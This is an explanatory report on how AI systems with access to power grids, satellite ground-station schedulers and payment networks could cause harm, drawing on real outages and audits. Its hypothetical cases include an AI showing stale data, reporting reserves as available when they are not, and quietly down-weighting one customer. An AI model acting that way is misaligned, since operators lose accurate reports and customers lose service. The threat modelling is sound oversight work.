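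In North America on 14 August 2003, the failures came one at a time, and the people running the grid didn't see what was happening. FirstEnergy, a utility in northern Ohio, began losing computer systems in its control room at 14:14, including its main monitoring and alarm systems. Between 15:05 and 15:57, three of its 345-kilovolt lines failed because the company had let trees grow too close to them. Its dispatchers had no backup tool to show them the state of the grid, so they didn't know they needed to act. MISO, which monitored the wider region, was working partly with data that wasn't live.

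Smaller lines in Ohio failed next. By 16:12 the grid of the northeastern United States and Ontario had broken into separate islands, and an area with about 50 million people had lost power. The Task Force estimated that the blackout cost the United States between $4 billion and $10 billion.

Nobody had sent a harmful command. The dispatchers had about an hour to reduce the load on the surviving lines, if necessary by disconnecting some customers, but they didn't. The Task Force concluded that FirstEnergy could have prevented the blackout, and it traced the causes back well before that afternoon. For example, the company had not studied how vulnerable the Cleveland and Akron area was to low voltage, and the regional reliability council had not checked the company's work.

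An AI system with read access alone could leave dispatchers as unaware of the grid's condition as they were in the 2003 blackout, by filtering out a critical alarm or presenting an old measurement as current. If the system also has write access, it will act on the false information. A dispatcher who reviews its proposals may not catch the error, because the review screen shows the same wrong data. The 2003 blackout is therefore a reason to give dispatchers an independent source of grid data even where a human must approve every command.

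### Voltage errors

Frequency is practically the same everywhere in a connected grid, but voltage differs from place to place. Voltage depends heavily on *reactive power*, the energy that equipment such as motors and transformers stores in magnetic and electric fields and then releases. Supplying reactive power at a location raises the voltage there, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. Reactive power can travel only short distances on heavily loaded lines, so each area needs its own means of controlling voltage.

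Low voltage can damage motors, and if it falls far enough, it can collapse uncontrollably. High voltage can exceed the insulation's limits and cause electric arcs. Power plants disconnect to avoid damage, which can worsen conditions for the plants that remain connected.

Mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power this way at 12:33 on 28 April 2025. It was Europe's most severe blackout in over 20 years and the first of its kind, according to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026). The panel found no single cause.

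That morning, power flows had been oscillating. The Spanish and French grid operators damped the oscillations with agreed measures, which also reduced the load on some lines. A lightly loaded line produces more reactive power than it uses, so the voltage rose, though it stayed within the permitted range. But Spain's range left little room for error, because its 400-kilovolt network could sometimes run at up to 435 kilovolts, compared with 420 in Portugal, and plants disconnected at voltages not much above 435 kilovolts.

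Several defences then failed to hold the voltage down. Many wind and solar plants kept their reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, so they did not respond to the voltage. Some conventional plants gave less voltage support than the rules required. Spain also had shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, but staff switched them by hand and had disconnected some during the oscillations, when the voltage was low. At 12:32 about 58% of the reactor capacity was in use, and there was no time to connect the rest.

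- At 12:32:57 a group of plants near Granada disconnected, taking 355 MW with it.
- At 12:33:16 the grid lost 727 MW near Badajoz.
- At 12:33:17 it lost another 928 MW across five provinces.
- At 12:33:21 Spain's alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnected.

The plants had been absorbing reactive power, so each disconnection raised the voltage further and caused more plants to disconnect. The sequence took 24 seconds. The grid collapsed after three losses totalling 2,010 MW, about two-thirds of the reference incident, which is the loss of generation that Europe's reserves are meant to replace. Automatic load shedding operated but could not stop a collapse caused by high voltage, because disconnecting customers lightens the load on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage.

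When a plant that keeps a fixed ratio of reactive to active power changes its output quickly, its reactive power changes just as quickly, and the voltage jumps. Some plants had no limit on how fast they could change their output, and the ENTSO-E panel found that the effect on voltage was sometimes comparable to switching a piece of grid equipment. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, a summary of the investigation, lists rapid output reductions among the contributing factors. An AI system could calculate a correct setpoint for every plant and still disturb the voltage by sending all of them in the same second.

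Ordinary equipment and people following ordinary procedures were enough to cause the Iberian blackout. The panel's list of causes includes no AI system or attack. ENTSO-E has also blamed high voltage for a blackout in North Macedonia, according to an April 2026 report by Balkan Green Energy News.

Voltage problems are hard to prevent by limiting an AI system's commands. A limit in megawatts is easy to write and would catch the case of the 430,000 cars, but it would probably have allowed most of the individual changes in Spain. To catch those, a check would have to predict how each command would affect the local voltage, given everything else happening in the area.

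### Reserves that exist only on paper

A sudden loss of supply is obvious immediately, but a breach of the N-1 rule can go unnoticed until another component fails. Reserves can also shrink unnoticed over months while customers see no difference.

Suppose an AI system chooses which plants and batteries provide containment reserve. The grid needs 3,000 MW, and the schedule shows 3,000 MW. But the system has been choosing the cheapest offers, and 600 MW of them come from batteries that are often nearly empty, so only 2,400 MW would respond. In March the grid suddenly loses 2,000 MW of supply. The reserve covers the loss, and everyone takes that as evidence that the system works. In November the grid loses 2,800 MW, which is 400 MW more than the real reserve, and the frequency keeps falling until load shedding starts.

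The same can happen if the system schedules too much maintenance in one season, or keeps plants running that can't control voltage. None of these decisions looks like a harmful command. Each saves a little money and leaves the frequency at 50 Hz, so cost and frequency, the figures managers are most likely to watch, look good.

The investigations show that even without AI, grids lose safety margins, and the loss can go unnoticed and uncorrected until a blackout. Spain's rules required conventional plants to match a reference for reactive power at least 75% of the time, but plants that failed to do so faced no economic consequence, and the rules did not specify how quickly plants had to respond. Many protection settings also departed from the requirements or did not suit the grid. In Ohio, FirstEnergy was not monitoring its reactive power reserves as the rules required.

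An owner can check whether the reserves will supply power when needed by testing them, for example by calling on a battery without warning. Reading the schedule isn't enough, particularly if the AI system that chose the reserves also reports on their availability.

### How bad could it get?

The three blackouts were much shorter than the months without electricity across whole countries that accounts of grid attacks often describe. The table's figures for Iberia come from the trade publication Digital Substation.

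| Blackout | Extent | Time to restore power |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 2015 | About 225,000 customers | A few hours |
| Spain and Portugal, 2025 | All demand: 25,638 MW in Spain and 5,900 MW in Portugal | 16 hours in Spain, 12 in Portugal |
| North America, 2003 | 61,800 MW, about 50 million people | Up to 4 days in parts of the United States |

Parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week in 2003. That is much shorter than a blackout lasting months, but even a few hours without power can kill people who depend on medical equipment at home.

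The Spanish plants that disconnected at 12:33 made the blackout worse, but disconnecting protected them from damage by the high voltage, so most could run again once the grid was ready. Restarting a grid takes hours because many plants need outside electricity before they can produce any. Grid operators begin with a few *black-start* generators, which can start on their own, then gradually add other plants and customers while keeping supply and demand matched.

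*Business Blackout*, a 2015 report by the insurance market Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge, gives the best-known estimate of a much worse case. In one version of its scenario, malicious software damages 50 generators in the eastern United States with a combined output of 18,000 MW, about 10% of capacity. Half the supply returns after three days and 90% after three weeks. Households and businesses lose $130 billion directly, at least 13 times the Task Force's estimate for 2003.

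A later threat model, based on restart times, found that losses on this scale would be hard to cause. Steam-driven plants that have disconnected undamaged can run again in 18 to 24 hours. Most gas plants and renewables, which together make up about 60% of American capacity, come back faster. If 10% of generation stayed broken, the other 90% could therefore return within about a day. Keeping half the supply off for longer would mean damaging perhaps 400 generators instead of 50. The analysis was preliminary, from a two-week research sprint, but its main argument is simple arithmetic and seems sound. A grid with little spare capacity during extreme heat or cold would do worse.

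Part of the argument doesn't apply to an AI operator, however. Much of the reassurance in such analyses comes from how hard it is for an outside attacker to break into hundreds of separate control systems and stay hidden in them for months. A company that legitimately holds credentials for many grid operators doesn't face that difficulty, and a faulty update to its model could reach all of them on the same day. Protection and restoration would still limit the damage.

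Loss of trust could also prolong an outage. In 2021, criminals attacked the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company. The pipeline's controls were unaffected, but the company shut the pipeline down for six days because it could not tell how far the attack had spread. A grid operator whose AI system had just caused a blackout would face a similar decision. It might have to restore power without the AI system, using staff who had not done the work by hand for years, while engineers tried to work out which measurements and settings they could trust.

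Power shortages would last longer if wrong commands damaged equipment. Large transformers and generators are built for a particular site and take months to manufacture, and few spares exist. In 2009, a failure of heavy machinery at Russia's 6,400 MW Sayano-Shushenskaya hydroelectric plant killed 75 people and wrecked most of the plant, which took years to rebuild. If a grid lost many large transformers or generators at once, its owners could be rationing electricity for months after power first returned.

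A wrong command could cause widespread equipment damage only if protection also failed at many sites. Experts disagree about whether commands alone can destroy a large generator outside a controlled test with its protection switched off. The ability to change protection settings is therefore the most worrying form of write access. Thresholds that are too sensitive disconnect healthy plants and spread a blackout, as in Spain, while thresholds that are too tolerant leave machines connected until they break. If one AI system loaded the same wrong thresholds across a whole region, a fault that would normally interrupt supply for a day could destroy equipment that takes months to replace.

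## What can go wrong when software schedules satellite ground stations?

A company that flies satellites in low orbit can reach each of them only intermittently, whereas a grid's control room has a constant link to its power plants. Such a satellite circles the Earth about every 90 minutes, and an antenna on the ground can communicate with it only while it is above the horizon, often for about ten minutes. Engineers call this window a *pass*. During a pass, the ground station sends commands (the *uplink*) and receives images, measurements and reports on the satellite's condition (the *downlink*). Geostationary satellites stay above one point on the equator, so their ground stations nearly always have them in view.

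A satellite in low orbit passes over many parts of the world, so its owner needs antennas in many places. SatNews' *SmallSat Europe Speaker Focus* (2026) explains that owners can't afford to build and staff them at every latitude. Many rent time from a company that runs a network of stations. According to AWS, a customer of Amazon's service books a contact by selecting a satellite, a station, and a start and end time, then uses it to send commands or receive data.

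Even if booking software cannot command a satellite, it can do harm by leaving the satellite's owner without an antenna when the owner urgently needs to send a command.

### Sharing out the antennas

Suppose 60 satellites each need six 10-minute passes a day, or 3,600 minutes of antenna time in total. Three antennas provide 3 × 1,440 = 4,320 minutes, so every pass fits. If one antenna breaks, the other two provide 2,880 minutes, which is 720 too few, so the scheduler has to drop 72 of the 360 passes.

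This is a best case because it assumes no gaps between passes. If an antenna needs two minutes to turn to the next satellite, each pass takes 12 minutes. Three antennas can then serve all 360 passes with no time to spare, but two can serve only 240, so the scheduler has to drop 120.

The scheduler could take one or two passes from every satellite, which many owners would hardly notice, or all six from 12 satellites and none from the other 48. Both schedules complete the same number of passes, so software that only maximises this number rates them equally, and whoever sets the priorities decides whose satellites lose contact.

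Antennas are sometimes out of service for years. According to NASA, its 70-metre dish at Goldstone, California, rotated too far while tracking the Juno probe on 16 September 2025, straining cables and breaking water pipes. Investigators blamed software weaknesses, human error and an undocumented failure, Gizmodo reports. Repairs will last until October 2028, according to Universe Magazine's *Pressure on employees cost NASA $4.6 million in losses*.

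Scheduling suits computers because it consists of many yes-or-no decisions under fixed rules. *Scalable Ground Station Selection for Large LEO Constellations* (2025) treats the choice of stations and contacts as an integer program, a calculation whose unknowns are whole numbers. In a simple version, each possible contact gets a value x, which is 1 if the contact takes place and 0 if it doesn't, and a weight w for its importance. The software then looks for the schedule with the highest total:

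w1 × x1 + w2 × x2 + … + wn × xn

If two passes overlap on the same antenna, the software can schedule at most one of them, and it uses weights to set their priority. If one customer's passes have a weight of 2 and all others have a weight of 1, the software will drop another customer's pass in almost any conflict with that customer. Changing one number in a settings file can therefore shift lost antenna time from one customer to another.

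### Who uses machine learning for it?

Integer programming can schedule antennas without machine learning. China's remote-sensing ground station has used conventional optimisation to schedule its antennas, according to *Free-Placement Optimization of Ground Station Locations for Low-Earth Orbit Satellites* (2026). Machine learning is attractive when there are so many rules that experts rely on experience.

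NASA's Deep Space Network communicates with probes far from Earth. People schedule it one week at a time, and each week's schedule takes about five months to finalize, including several weeks of negotiation between missions. In *Scheduling the NASA Deep Space Network with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Goh, Venkataram and colleagues trained a model to do part of this work by trial and error. They used a week from 2016 with 286 requests for a total of 1,770 hours. Twelve antennas offer 2,016 hours a week, but the week was still overcrowded because spacecraft often cluster in the same part of the sky and need the same antennas at the same time. The antennas also need time for setup and maintenance.

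The model only chose which request to place next, and ordinary code then found an antenna and a time. For each request, the model earned a reward equal to the time allocated divided by the time requested. A fully met eight-hour request therefore earned one point, while eight fully met one-hour requests earned eight points for the same antenna time. The formula gives no extra credit for urgent contacts, and it favours short requests when time is scarce, although Goh and colleagues wanted to make the schedule fairer. They compared the trained model only with an untrained one that chose at random, and presented the result as a proof of concept for drafting schedules.

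Commercial products go further, at least according to the companies that sell them. Stottler Henke (2026) announced in January that its "AI" scheduler had fully replaced a system from 1992 in the US Space Force's Satellite Control Network. The label alone doesn't establish whether the scheduler learns from data. ATLAS Space Operations' software uses machine learning to find the best times to contact a satellite, according to Nanosats.eu's company profile, *ATLAS Space Operations*.

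Other companies offer AI that plans both what satellites do and when they make contact. According to an AWS blog post, Cognitive Space's software plans observations and downlinks using priorities that the customer sets. In January 2026, Antaris and Infostellar said they would connect a network of ground stations to an AI-powered planning platform so that customers can automate the booking and execution of passes (SatNews, 2026). None of these descriptions shows how often a learned model makes the final decision about who gets an antenna.

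### Missed contacts

A missed pass matters most when a satellite has to avoid a collision. Suppose a satellite will come dangerously close to a piece of debris at 20:00, and its owner has contacts at 14:00 and 18:00. A small push along the satellite's path changes how long each orbit takes, so the satellite drifts away from its predicted position by roughly three times the change in speed multiplied by the time since the push. A push of 1 centimetre per second just after the 14:00 contact moves the satellite about 650 metres by 20:00. If the scheduler drops that contact, the owner has to wait until 18:00, when the same push moves the satellite only about 220 metres and moving it as far as before takes three times as much fuel. If the scheduler drops both contacts, the owner can't send the command in time.

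Missed passes also delay data. If a weather satellite can store eight hours of images and has a pass every four hours, one missed pass only delays the images. If it misses two in a row, its memory fills up and it loses four hours of images before the next pass.

Four failures between 2016 and 2025 show what happens when ground systems stop updating satellites or send out wrong data. According to the published explanations, the causes were faulty software, mishandled equipment, an attack and an upgrade, and none involved an AI scheduler.

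Europe's Galileo navigation system failed in July 2019 because its satellites stopped getting fresh data. Receivers calculate a position using predictions of each satellite's orbit and clock, which ground computers make and the satellites broadcast. Receivers shouldn't rely on data more than four hours old. On 10 July, during an upgrade of the control centres, the ground system stopped producing correct predictions. The satellites still worked, but their data became outdated. The European GNSS Service Centre says the interruption lasted six days, and service resumed on 18 July. De Selding reported in *Galileo July outage caused by ‘mishandling & improper installation of equipment’* that an independent review blamed improper installation and the mishandling of temporary equipment.

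Galileo's positioning service still met its target for July, with 81% availability. The target was 77% over 30 days, which allows almost seven days of complete failure. A customer who rents antennas under a monthly guarantee could have the same problem, because the provider can meet the guarantee even if all the missed passes fall in the week when the customer needs them.

On 24 July 2025, users around the world lost their connection to Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, for about two and a half hours. Starlink had more than six million users in about 140 countries, according to TechCentral's *Starlink suffers rare global outage*. Central software on the ground constantly reassigns users to new satellites as the old ones move away. This software failed after an upgrade to the ground computers, according to *Starlink Outage Analysis* (2025) by ThousandEyes, which monitors internet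 services. ThousandEyes could rule out broken satellites from the pattern alone, because service failed everywhere at once. A broken satellite would have caused outages that moved around the world with its orbit. The Ukrainian military was among the users affected, and some customers had trouble until the next day, according to Mezha's *The cause of the global Starlink outage was technical work*.

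### Wrong uploads

An on-time contact can do more damage than a missed one if it carries wrong data. GPS satellites broadcast their own time and a small correction that receivers use to convert it to UTC, the standard for civil time. On 25 and 26 January 2016, some satellites broadcast a wrong correction for almost 14 hours. The US Air Force traced the error to ground software and said it arose when the oldest satellite left the constellation, according to GPS World's *Air Force determines cause of GPS timing issue*.

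Kovach, Mendicki and colleagues reconstructed the event in *GPS Receiver Impact from the UTC Offset (UTCO) Anomaly of 25-26 January* (2016). The timing error was 13 microseconds, over 300 times the 40 nanoseconds that the GPS standard normally allows. Navigation still worked because it uses GPS time without the correction to UTC. But the error disrupted many receivers that supply precise time, a service that electricity grids and financial firms use.

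The GPS operators didn't know about the error until users reported it. The Air Force confirmed it more than eight hours after the first wrong broadcast and three minutes after yet another satellite had started to broadcast the wrong correction.

The slow pace of uploads limited the damage. Operators normally update each of the 30 satellites about once a day, so only 15 had received the wrong correction when they stopped the uploads. Every user could still receive correct data from at least one of the others. During the repair, operators made about ten uploads an hour. At that rate, the wrong correction would have reached all 30 satellites in about three hours, long before anyone noticed. Automation that speeds up routine uploads could therefore remove the unintended protection that the slow pace provided.

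A simple check would have caught this error. The correction's reference date was in May 2014, but it should have been about 70 hours in the future. Kovach and colleagues recommend checking data after the ground system prepares it and before it goes up to the satellites. Such a check works the same whether a person, a fixed program or an AI system prepared the upload, but it would miss a wrong correction with a plausible date.

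Harmful commands can also go to equipment on the ground. On 24 February 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine, attackers used valid management commands to disable tens of thousands of modems on KA-SAT, a satellite internet network owned by the American company Viasat. The attackers in Ukraine's control rooms had likewise used valid commands to open breakers in 2015. Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) reports that the company found no evidence of damage to the satellite. The network was largely stable within hours and fully stable within several days, but many customers needed new modems, and Viasat had shipped nearly 30,000 by the end of March.

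The attack also disrupted remote monitoring and control of 5,800 wind turbines in Germany, a number The Record's *NSA, Viasat say 2022 hack was two incidents* also gives. A turbine's own controller can keep it running without a satellite link, but its operator can't see a fault or send a new setpoint. A satellite network failure can therefore leave operators with less control over a grid's power plants.

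### Cutting off one customer or country

The KA-SAT attack hit only one part of the network, which served mainly households. Viasat's government and mobile customers on the same satellite kept their service. Someone with access to the management system can therefore cut off one group of users without affecting the others.

A scheduler can do the same less visibly by giving one customer's requests a low weight. Suppose the network in the example has lost an antenna and must drop 20% of all passes. A customer with five satellites that requests 30 passes a day should expect to lose about six. Losing eight in one day would look like bad luck. But if the customer lost eight every day for 30 days, it would lose 240 passes instead of about 180, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. The customer can only make this comparison if it knows how many passes everyone else lost, and the company that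 runs the scheduler holds those figures.

Unequal treatment can also follow from ordinary sales rules. Leaf Space, an Italian ground-station company, has an automated scheduler that assigns guaranteed passes four days ahead. Customers who book on demand share what is left, so the pass they need may already be gone, as *Multi-Paradigm Contact Scheduling* acknowledges. The company has added three more ways to get time, including exclusive use of an antenna, and customers using all five compete for the same equipment. A customer who loses passes may not be able to tell whether the cause is its contract, a software error or a decision to exclude it. Starlink's coverage decisions in Ukraine, discussed later, raise the question of exclusion more openly.

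### What limits the harm?

Satellites typically carry out stored commands between passes over ground stations, and many can switch to a safe mode after a fault, keeping their batteries charged while they wait for contact. Most missions can therefore tolerate a few missed passes. This autonomy helps less with avoiding collisions unless the satellite can plan its own manoeuvres, and it doesn't help at all if the stored commands are wrong.

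Receivers on the ground can protect their users too. During the Galileo outage, receivers that also used GPS or other systems kept working, while those that relied on Galileo alone could not calculate a position, according to AIN's *Europe's Galileo GNSS Malfunction Was 'Major Incident'* (2019). In the GPS case, receivers that checked the date on the correction rejected it. The error did not affect eLoran, a time and navigation signal from ground-based radio transmitters, according to slides from Chronos Technology (2016).

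A receiver with a good clock can also keep time by itself for a while. A clock that runs fast by one part in 100 billion gains less than a microsecond a day, which is accurate enough for many uses during an outage like Galileo's. But the receiver must first detect that the satellite signal is wrong, or it will adjust its clock to match the error.

Backup stations replace lost antenna time. In the example, a second company that could supply 720 minutes a day would save all 72 passes. KSAT, a Norwegian company with 135 antennas, offers access to partner networks for this reason. A backup is much less useful if both companies depend on the same scheduling software or login accounts, because one fault could stop both. Galileo had two control centres, in Italy and Germany, but the failure happened during an upgrade, when neither could back up the other as usual, a European Commission spokesperson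 told Inside GNSS's *Brussels View*.

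## What can go wrong in payment and clearing networks?

A wrong entry in a payment network changes who owns money, and the new owner may spend it before anyone notices. That can make it harder to correct than a wrong antenna schedule, which causes a satellite's owner to miss some contacts that the next day's schedule can make up.

When someone pays a customer of another bank, the payer's bank has to pass the money to the recipient's bank. A *payment system* carries out these transfers, usually between accounts that the banks hold at the central bank. The American central bank, the Federal Reserve (the Fed), runs Fedwire, a *real-time gross settlement* system that settles each payment separately and immediately. Other systems collect payments for some hours and then transfer only the net amount each bank owes.

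Many trades in shares, bonds and derivatives also pass through a *central counterparty*, a clearing house that becomes the buyer to every seller and the seller to every buyer. If one firm fails, the clearing house should still pay that firm's trading partners. The clearing house protects itself by collecting *margin*, a deposit meant to cover its losses if a member can't pay.

### How one missing payment spreads

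Suppose bank A owes bank B $100 million, B owes bank C $90 million and C owes A $80 million. Three separate payments would move $270 million. *Netting* replaces them with a single amount that each bank pays or receives.

| Bank | Owes | Expects | Net result | Net result without C's payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 80 | Pays 20 | Pays 100 |
| B | 90 | 100 | Receives 10 | Receives 10 |
| C | 80 | 90 | Receives 10 | Receives 90 |

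If software wrongly removes C's payment, A has to find $100 million instead of $20 million. C gains the same $80 million that A loses, so the amounts paid and received still match, and checking the totals would not reveal the error.

The shortfall can spread if the banks settle each payment separately and rely on incoming money to make their own payments. For example, suppose A starts the day with $20 million, B with nothing and C with $80 million. C pays A the $80 million it owes, A pays B $100 million, and B pays C $90 million. The banks have settled $270 million of debts with $100 million of cash. But if software blocks C's payment, A can't pay B, and B can't pay C. Blocking one $80 million payment leaves $270 million unpaid, although C still has its money and no bank has made a loss.

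Real banks keep some spare cash and can borrow more, so one missing payment rarely stops the others. But holding spare cash is expensive, so banks try not to keep much more than they need. A bank that doesn't receive an expected payment may also hold back its own payments as a precaution, which leaves other banks short.

### Why a wrong payment is hard to reverse

*Settlement finality* is the legal rule that a completed transfer stands, even if the payer made a mistake or goes bankrupt an hour later. Without it, a recipient could not safely use the money to pay someone else, because a court might later take it back. The rule also means that an administrator who finds a wrong transfer can't restore the old balances. Someone has to arrange a new payment in the opposite direction.

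A mistaken payment can be harder to reverse than a mistaken command on a power grid. If a bank pays $200 million instead of $150 million, it needs the recipient to send back $50 million, and the recipient may dispute the mistake or have already moved the money abroad. A dispatcher who finds that a wind farm has a setpoint of 150 megawatts instead of 200 can correct it within minutes with one command.

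Recovering a mistaken payment can take weeks, even when the recipient is willing to return it. In *Fiscal Service's Sensitive Payment Systems' Controls are Generally Adequate* (2026), the Treasury Office of Inspector General, an internal auditor of the US Treasury, describes a federal agency that submitted six batches of international payments twice. The duplicates came to nearly $300,000. Each duplicate batch had the same number as the original, but the payment software didn't check for repeated numbers. The agency recovered the money 38 days after paying it.

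A wrong payment damages no equipment and the recipient can return it in full, whereas no later command can undo the harm from a grid setpoint that triggers a blackout. A wrongly blocked payment is easier to correct than a wrongly released one because the bank still has the money, but the delay can put the payer in default on a contract.

### Four kinds of write access

An AI system that can release or block payments has the most direct control. Banks already use software to hold suspicious payments, and a fraud model that became too strict could hold thousands of legitimate ones. Holding a payroll file for an hour overnight may do no harm, but an hour's delay just before the payment system closes can leave the recipient short of money until the next day. Wrongly released payments are worse because they are final once settled. As with grid commands, capping the size of each payment does little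 if the software can send a thousand small ones.

An AI system that can edit account data can misdirect money without altering the payment itself. Many organisations require one person to prepare a payment and another to approve it. If an AI system has changed a supplier's bank account number in the database, both people see the right name and amount, but the money goes to the wrong account.

Payment software may do little to catch bad data. The Treasury Office of Inspector General found that the US government's main payment system did not reject obviously invalid taxpayer numbers, such as nine identical digits. A search covering two months found more than 560,000 payments with such numbers, worth about $23 billion. Most of these payments were probably not mistakes, since 98% came from the tax authority, though the auditors could not tell how many were improper. But the government uses taxpayer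 numbers to check whether recipients owe it money, and it can't do that with invalid ones.

Changes to **margin or risk settings** can hurt many firms at once. Suppose a bank holds contracts worth $1 billion and the clearing house requires margin of 5%, or $50 million. If an AI system raises the rate to 8%, the bank has to find another $30 million, perhaps the same day. If 40 banks have similar positions, together they need $1.2 billion. Some may sell assets to get the cash, which pushes prices down and can cause a risk model to increase margin requirements again.

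If the margin rate is set too low, no one complains, and the shortfall is discovered only in an emergency, as with the grid reserves that existed only on paper. At 2%, the bank deposits only $20 million and is glad to get the rest back. If it later fails and the contracts lose 4% of their value before the clearing house can sell them, the loss is $40 million and the deposit covers half. The clearing house and its surviving members have to cover the other $20 million.

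An AI system that can **change the software** may gain all the other kinds of access, since the software controls which payments are released and which checks are run. It can also stop the whole network. Human error and conventional software have already caused failures of this kind.

### Bank of New York, 1985

In 1985 the Bank of New York was one of four institutions that cleared most trades in US government bonds for the big Wall Street brokers. It received bonds from sellers and passed them on to buyers over Fedwire, the Fed's transfer system. When bonds arrived, Fedwire automatically took payment for them from the bank's account. The bank got the money back when it delivered the bonds to the buyer.

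*Discount Window Lending* (Ennis and Price, 2015) describes a software failure at the Bank of New York. On 20 November 1985, the bank handled a record number of transfers. Its newly installed software had a flaw that made it fail at 32,000 transactions, and the failure damaged the database that held the delivery instructions for bonds. The next day the bank kept receiving and paying for bonds but could not send them on. It had overdrawn its account at the Fed by more than $20 billion by 2:15 p.m. and by nearly $30 billion by 8:30 p.m.

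The Fed kept Fedwire open into the night so the bank could deliver as much as possible and borrow from others. At 2:15 a.m. the bank took a $22.6 billion loan from the Fed, equal to 150% of its total assets and the largest such loan up to then. The bank miscalculated its position and overdrew its account by another $1 billion. It fixed the computers and repaid the Fed later that day.

People were slow to understand the problem. Early on 21 November the bank told the Fed only that it was still finishing the previous day's work. The Fed learned of a software fault at about 11:30, and that afternoon it learned that the fault was preventing deliveries. On 22 November, with the overdraft growing again, the Fed refused new bond transfers to the bank for about an hour and a half. This also caused harm, as some other firms became unwilling or unable to trade bonds among themselves. Cutting off a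 faulty AI system could have the same effect if many firms depend on the transfers it handles.

Paul Volcker, then chair of the Fed, argued that other banks would have run short of cash without the loan. Ennis and Price are less sure that the rescue was justified. Firms in a payment system have contracts with one another and can demand reliability or switch clearing banks, but they have less reason to do so if they expect the central bank to step in. The loan also cost the bank little, since its 7.5% interest rate was below the market rate. Their point also applies to AI operators if owners and suppliers assume that a central bank will cover the cost of a faulty update.

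### Knight Capital, 2012, and the Fed, 2021

Knight Capital, a large American trading firm, lost over $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. According to an order the US Securities and Exchange Commission issued the following year, staff had installed new trading software on seven of the firm's eight servers but missed the eighth, where obsolete code kept sending orders to the stock market. While trying to fill 212 customer orders, the firm made more than 4 million trades. Other firms had bought and sold in good faith, so Knight had to honor nearly all the trades, and within days it needed investors to rescue it.

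The failure began in trading, before clearing, but it shows how an error in one firm's software can create binding debts. The clearing house had no reason to reject the trades because they were real orders from an authorised member, much as the breaker commands in Ukraine came from legitimate accounts.

On 24 February 2021, the Federal Reserve's Fedwire and several of its other payment services went down for about four hours because of what the Fed described as its own operational error. Fedwire then carried over $3 trillion on an average day. A bank whose own computers fail can sometimes ask another bank to make its payments, but when the central bank's system fails, every bank loses the same service at once. Because the outage happened during the day, banks could still send most payments before closing. An equally long outage at the end of the day would have left them much less time.

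### The dispute over US Treasury payment systems

The best-documented recent dispute over access to a payment network concerns people's access, not an AI system's. The Bureau of the Fiscal Service, part of the US Treasury, made nearly 1.3 billion payments worth over $6 trillion in the 2025 fiscal year, more than 88% of all federal payments. A government agency prepares a payment file, which the bureau checks for errors. After an official at the agency certifies the file, the bureau sends it to the Federal Reserve for payment.

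On 20 January 2025 President Donald Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which the businessman Elon Musk then headed, and ordered agencies to give it full and prompt access to their unclassified computer systems, as far as the law allowed. DOGE staff at the Treasury wanted to study how payments worked and to flag foreign-aid payments for the State Department to review. A senior Treasury official lost his job after refusing to provide access, according to Government Executive (2026).

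TRT World's *US judge blocks Musk's DOGE from accessing Treasury payment systems* reports that Musk said he needed the Treasury payment data to stop fraud and waste. The Treasury team's leader, Thomas Krause, pointed to earlier audits that had found weaknesses in how the government detects fraudulent payments. Nineteen states sued in February 2025, arguing that DOGE had no legal right to access the systems and that its access endangered sensitive data, including the states' own bank details.

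#### What the staff could do

Two people had access during the period that auditors have examined so far. *Department of Government Efficiency* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, describes their access without naming them, but court records give their names.

| Person | Access | Ability to change anything |
|---|---|---|
| Krause | Watched while bureau staff opened systems for him | None; he had no account of his own |
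| Marko Elez, a software engineer | Could view, copy and print data in three payment systems | None intended; one system allowed changes for a day by mistake |
| Elez | Had copies of the source code of three systems | Could edit the copies, but not the working systems |

The mistake concerned the Secure Payment System, which agencies use to certify payments. The request for Elez's account had changed several times between read-only and read/write access, and the last version before approval was for read/write. An administrator granted that access on 31 January 2025, and the bureau corrected it the next day. Until then, the account had permission to alter payment data, including amounts.

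Elez did not use this permission. GAO found no evidence that he changed any data, and officials said he didn't receive his login details until 5 February, when staff guided him through the system. The Treasury Office of Inspector General also concluded that he never used the higher access. He resigned on 6 February, and the bureau removed his access that day. A letter by two Democratic senators, Warren and Wyden (2026), refers to access "for over a year", but by GAO's dates it lasted less than two weeks.

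Krause's access is harder to reconstruct because he watched while bureau employees opened the systems, and the logs recorded only the employees. The bureau therefore could not give GAO a full list of what he saw. Investigators would have the same problem with an AI system that worked through an employee's account.

#### What the auditors found

GAO examined 14 security controls that should have applied to Elez and found that the bureau had fully implemented five. He had not signed the bureau's security rules or completed its training. He also sent an unencrypted file with names and payment amounts for over 350 people to DOGE staff at another agency. The file had a password, but the email included the password. The bureau's software did not block the message, and staff discovered it only when they examined his laptop after he left.

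The inspector general was less critical, concluding that controls were "generally adequate" and that the bureau had followed its procedures for granting and removing access for 19 of 20 users. This doesn't contradict GAO's findings, because GAO concentrated on one person with unusually broad access who had not gone through the normal process. GAO's findings are more relevant to anyone planning to give an AI system an account, since that account would probably be an exception too.

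#### What the courts decided

A judge temporarily blocked DOGE's access in early February 2025. On 21 February, Judge Vargas, by then in charge of the states' case, issued a longer-lasting order in *New York v. Trump* (Vargas, 2025). She barred the Treasury's DOGE team from payment records and systems, but refused the states' request to stop it from developing a process to halt payments. She reasoned that the order should address only the harm the states had shown, which was the possible disclosure of their bank information.

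Vargas relaxed the order in April after the Treasury added vetting, training and security procedures. In May she allowed four DOGE employees access and stopped requiring the court's permission for others, as 94.7 Buck FM reported.

DOGE's opponents did worse in other courts. A federal appeals court ruled 2–1 that unions were unlikely to win a case over DOGE's access to data at the Treasury and two other agencies (TRT World's *US court allows Trump's DOGE to access sensitive data*). In March 2026, a court in Washington ruled for the Treasury because the plaintiffs had not challenged a "final agency action", roughly a completed decision with legal consequences (Bloomberg Government's *DOGE Defeats Unions’ Bid to Deny Access to Treasury Payment Data* (2026)).

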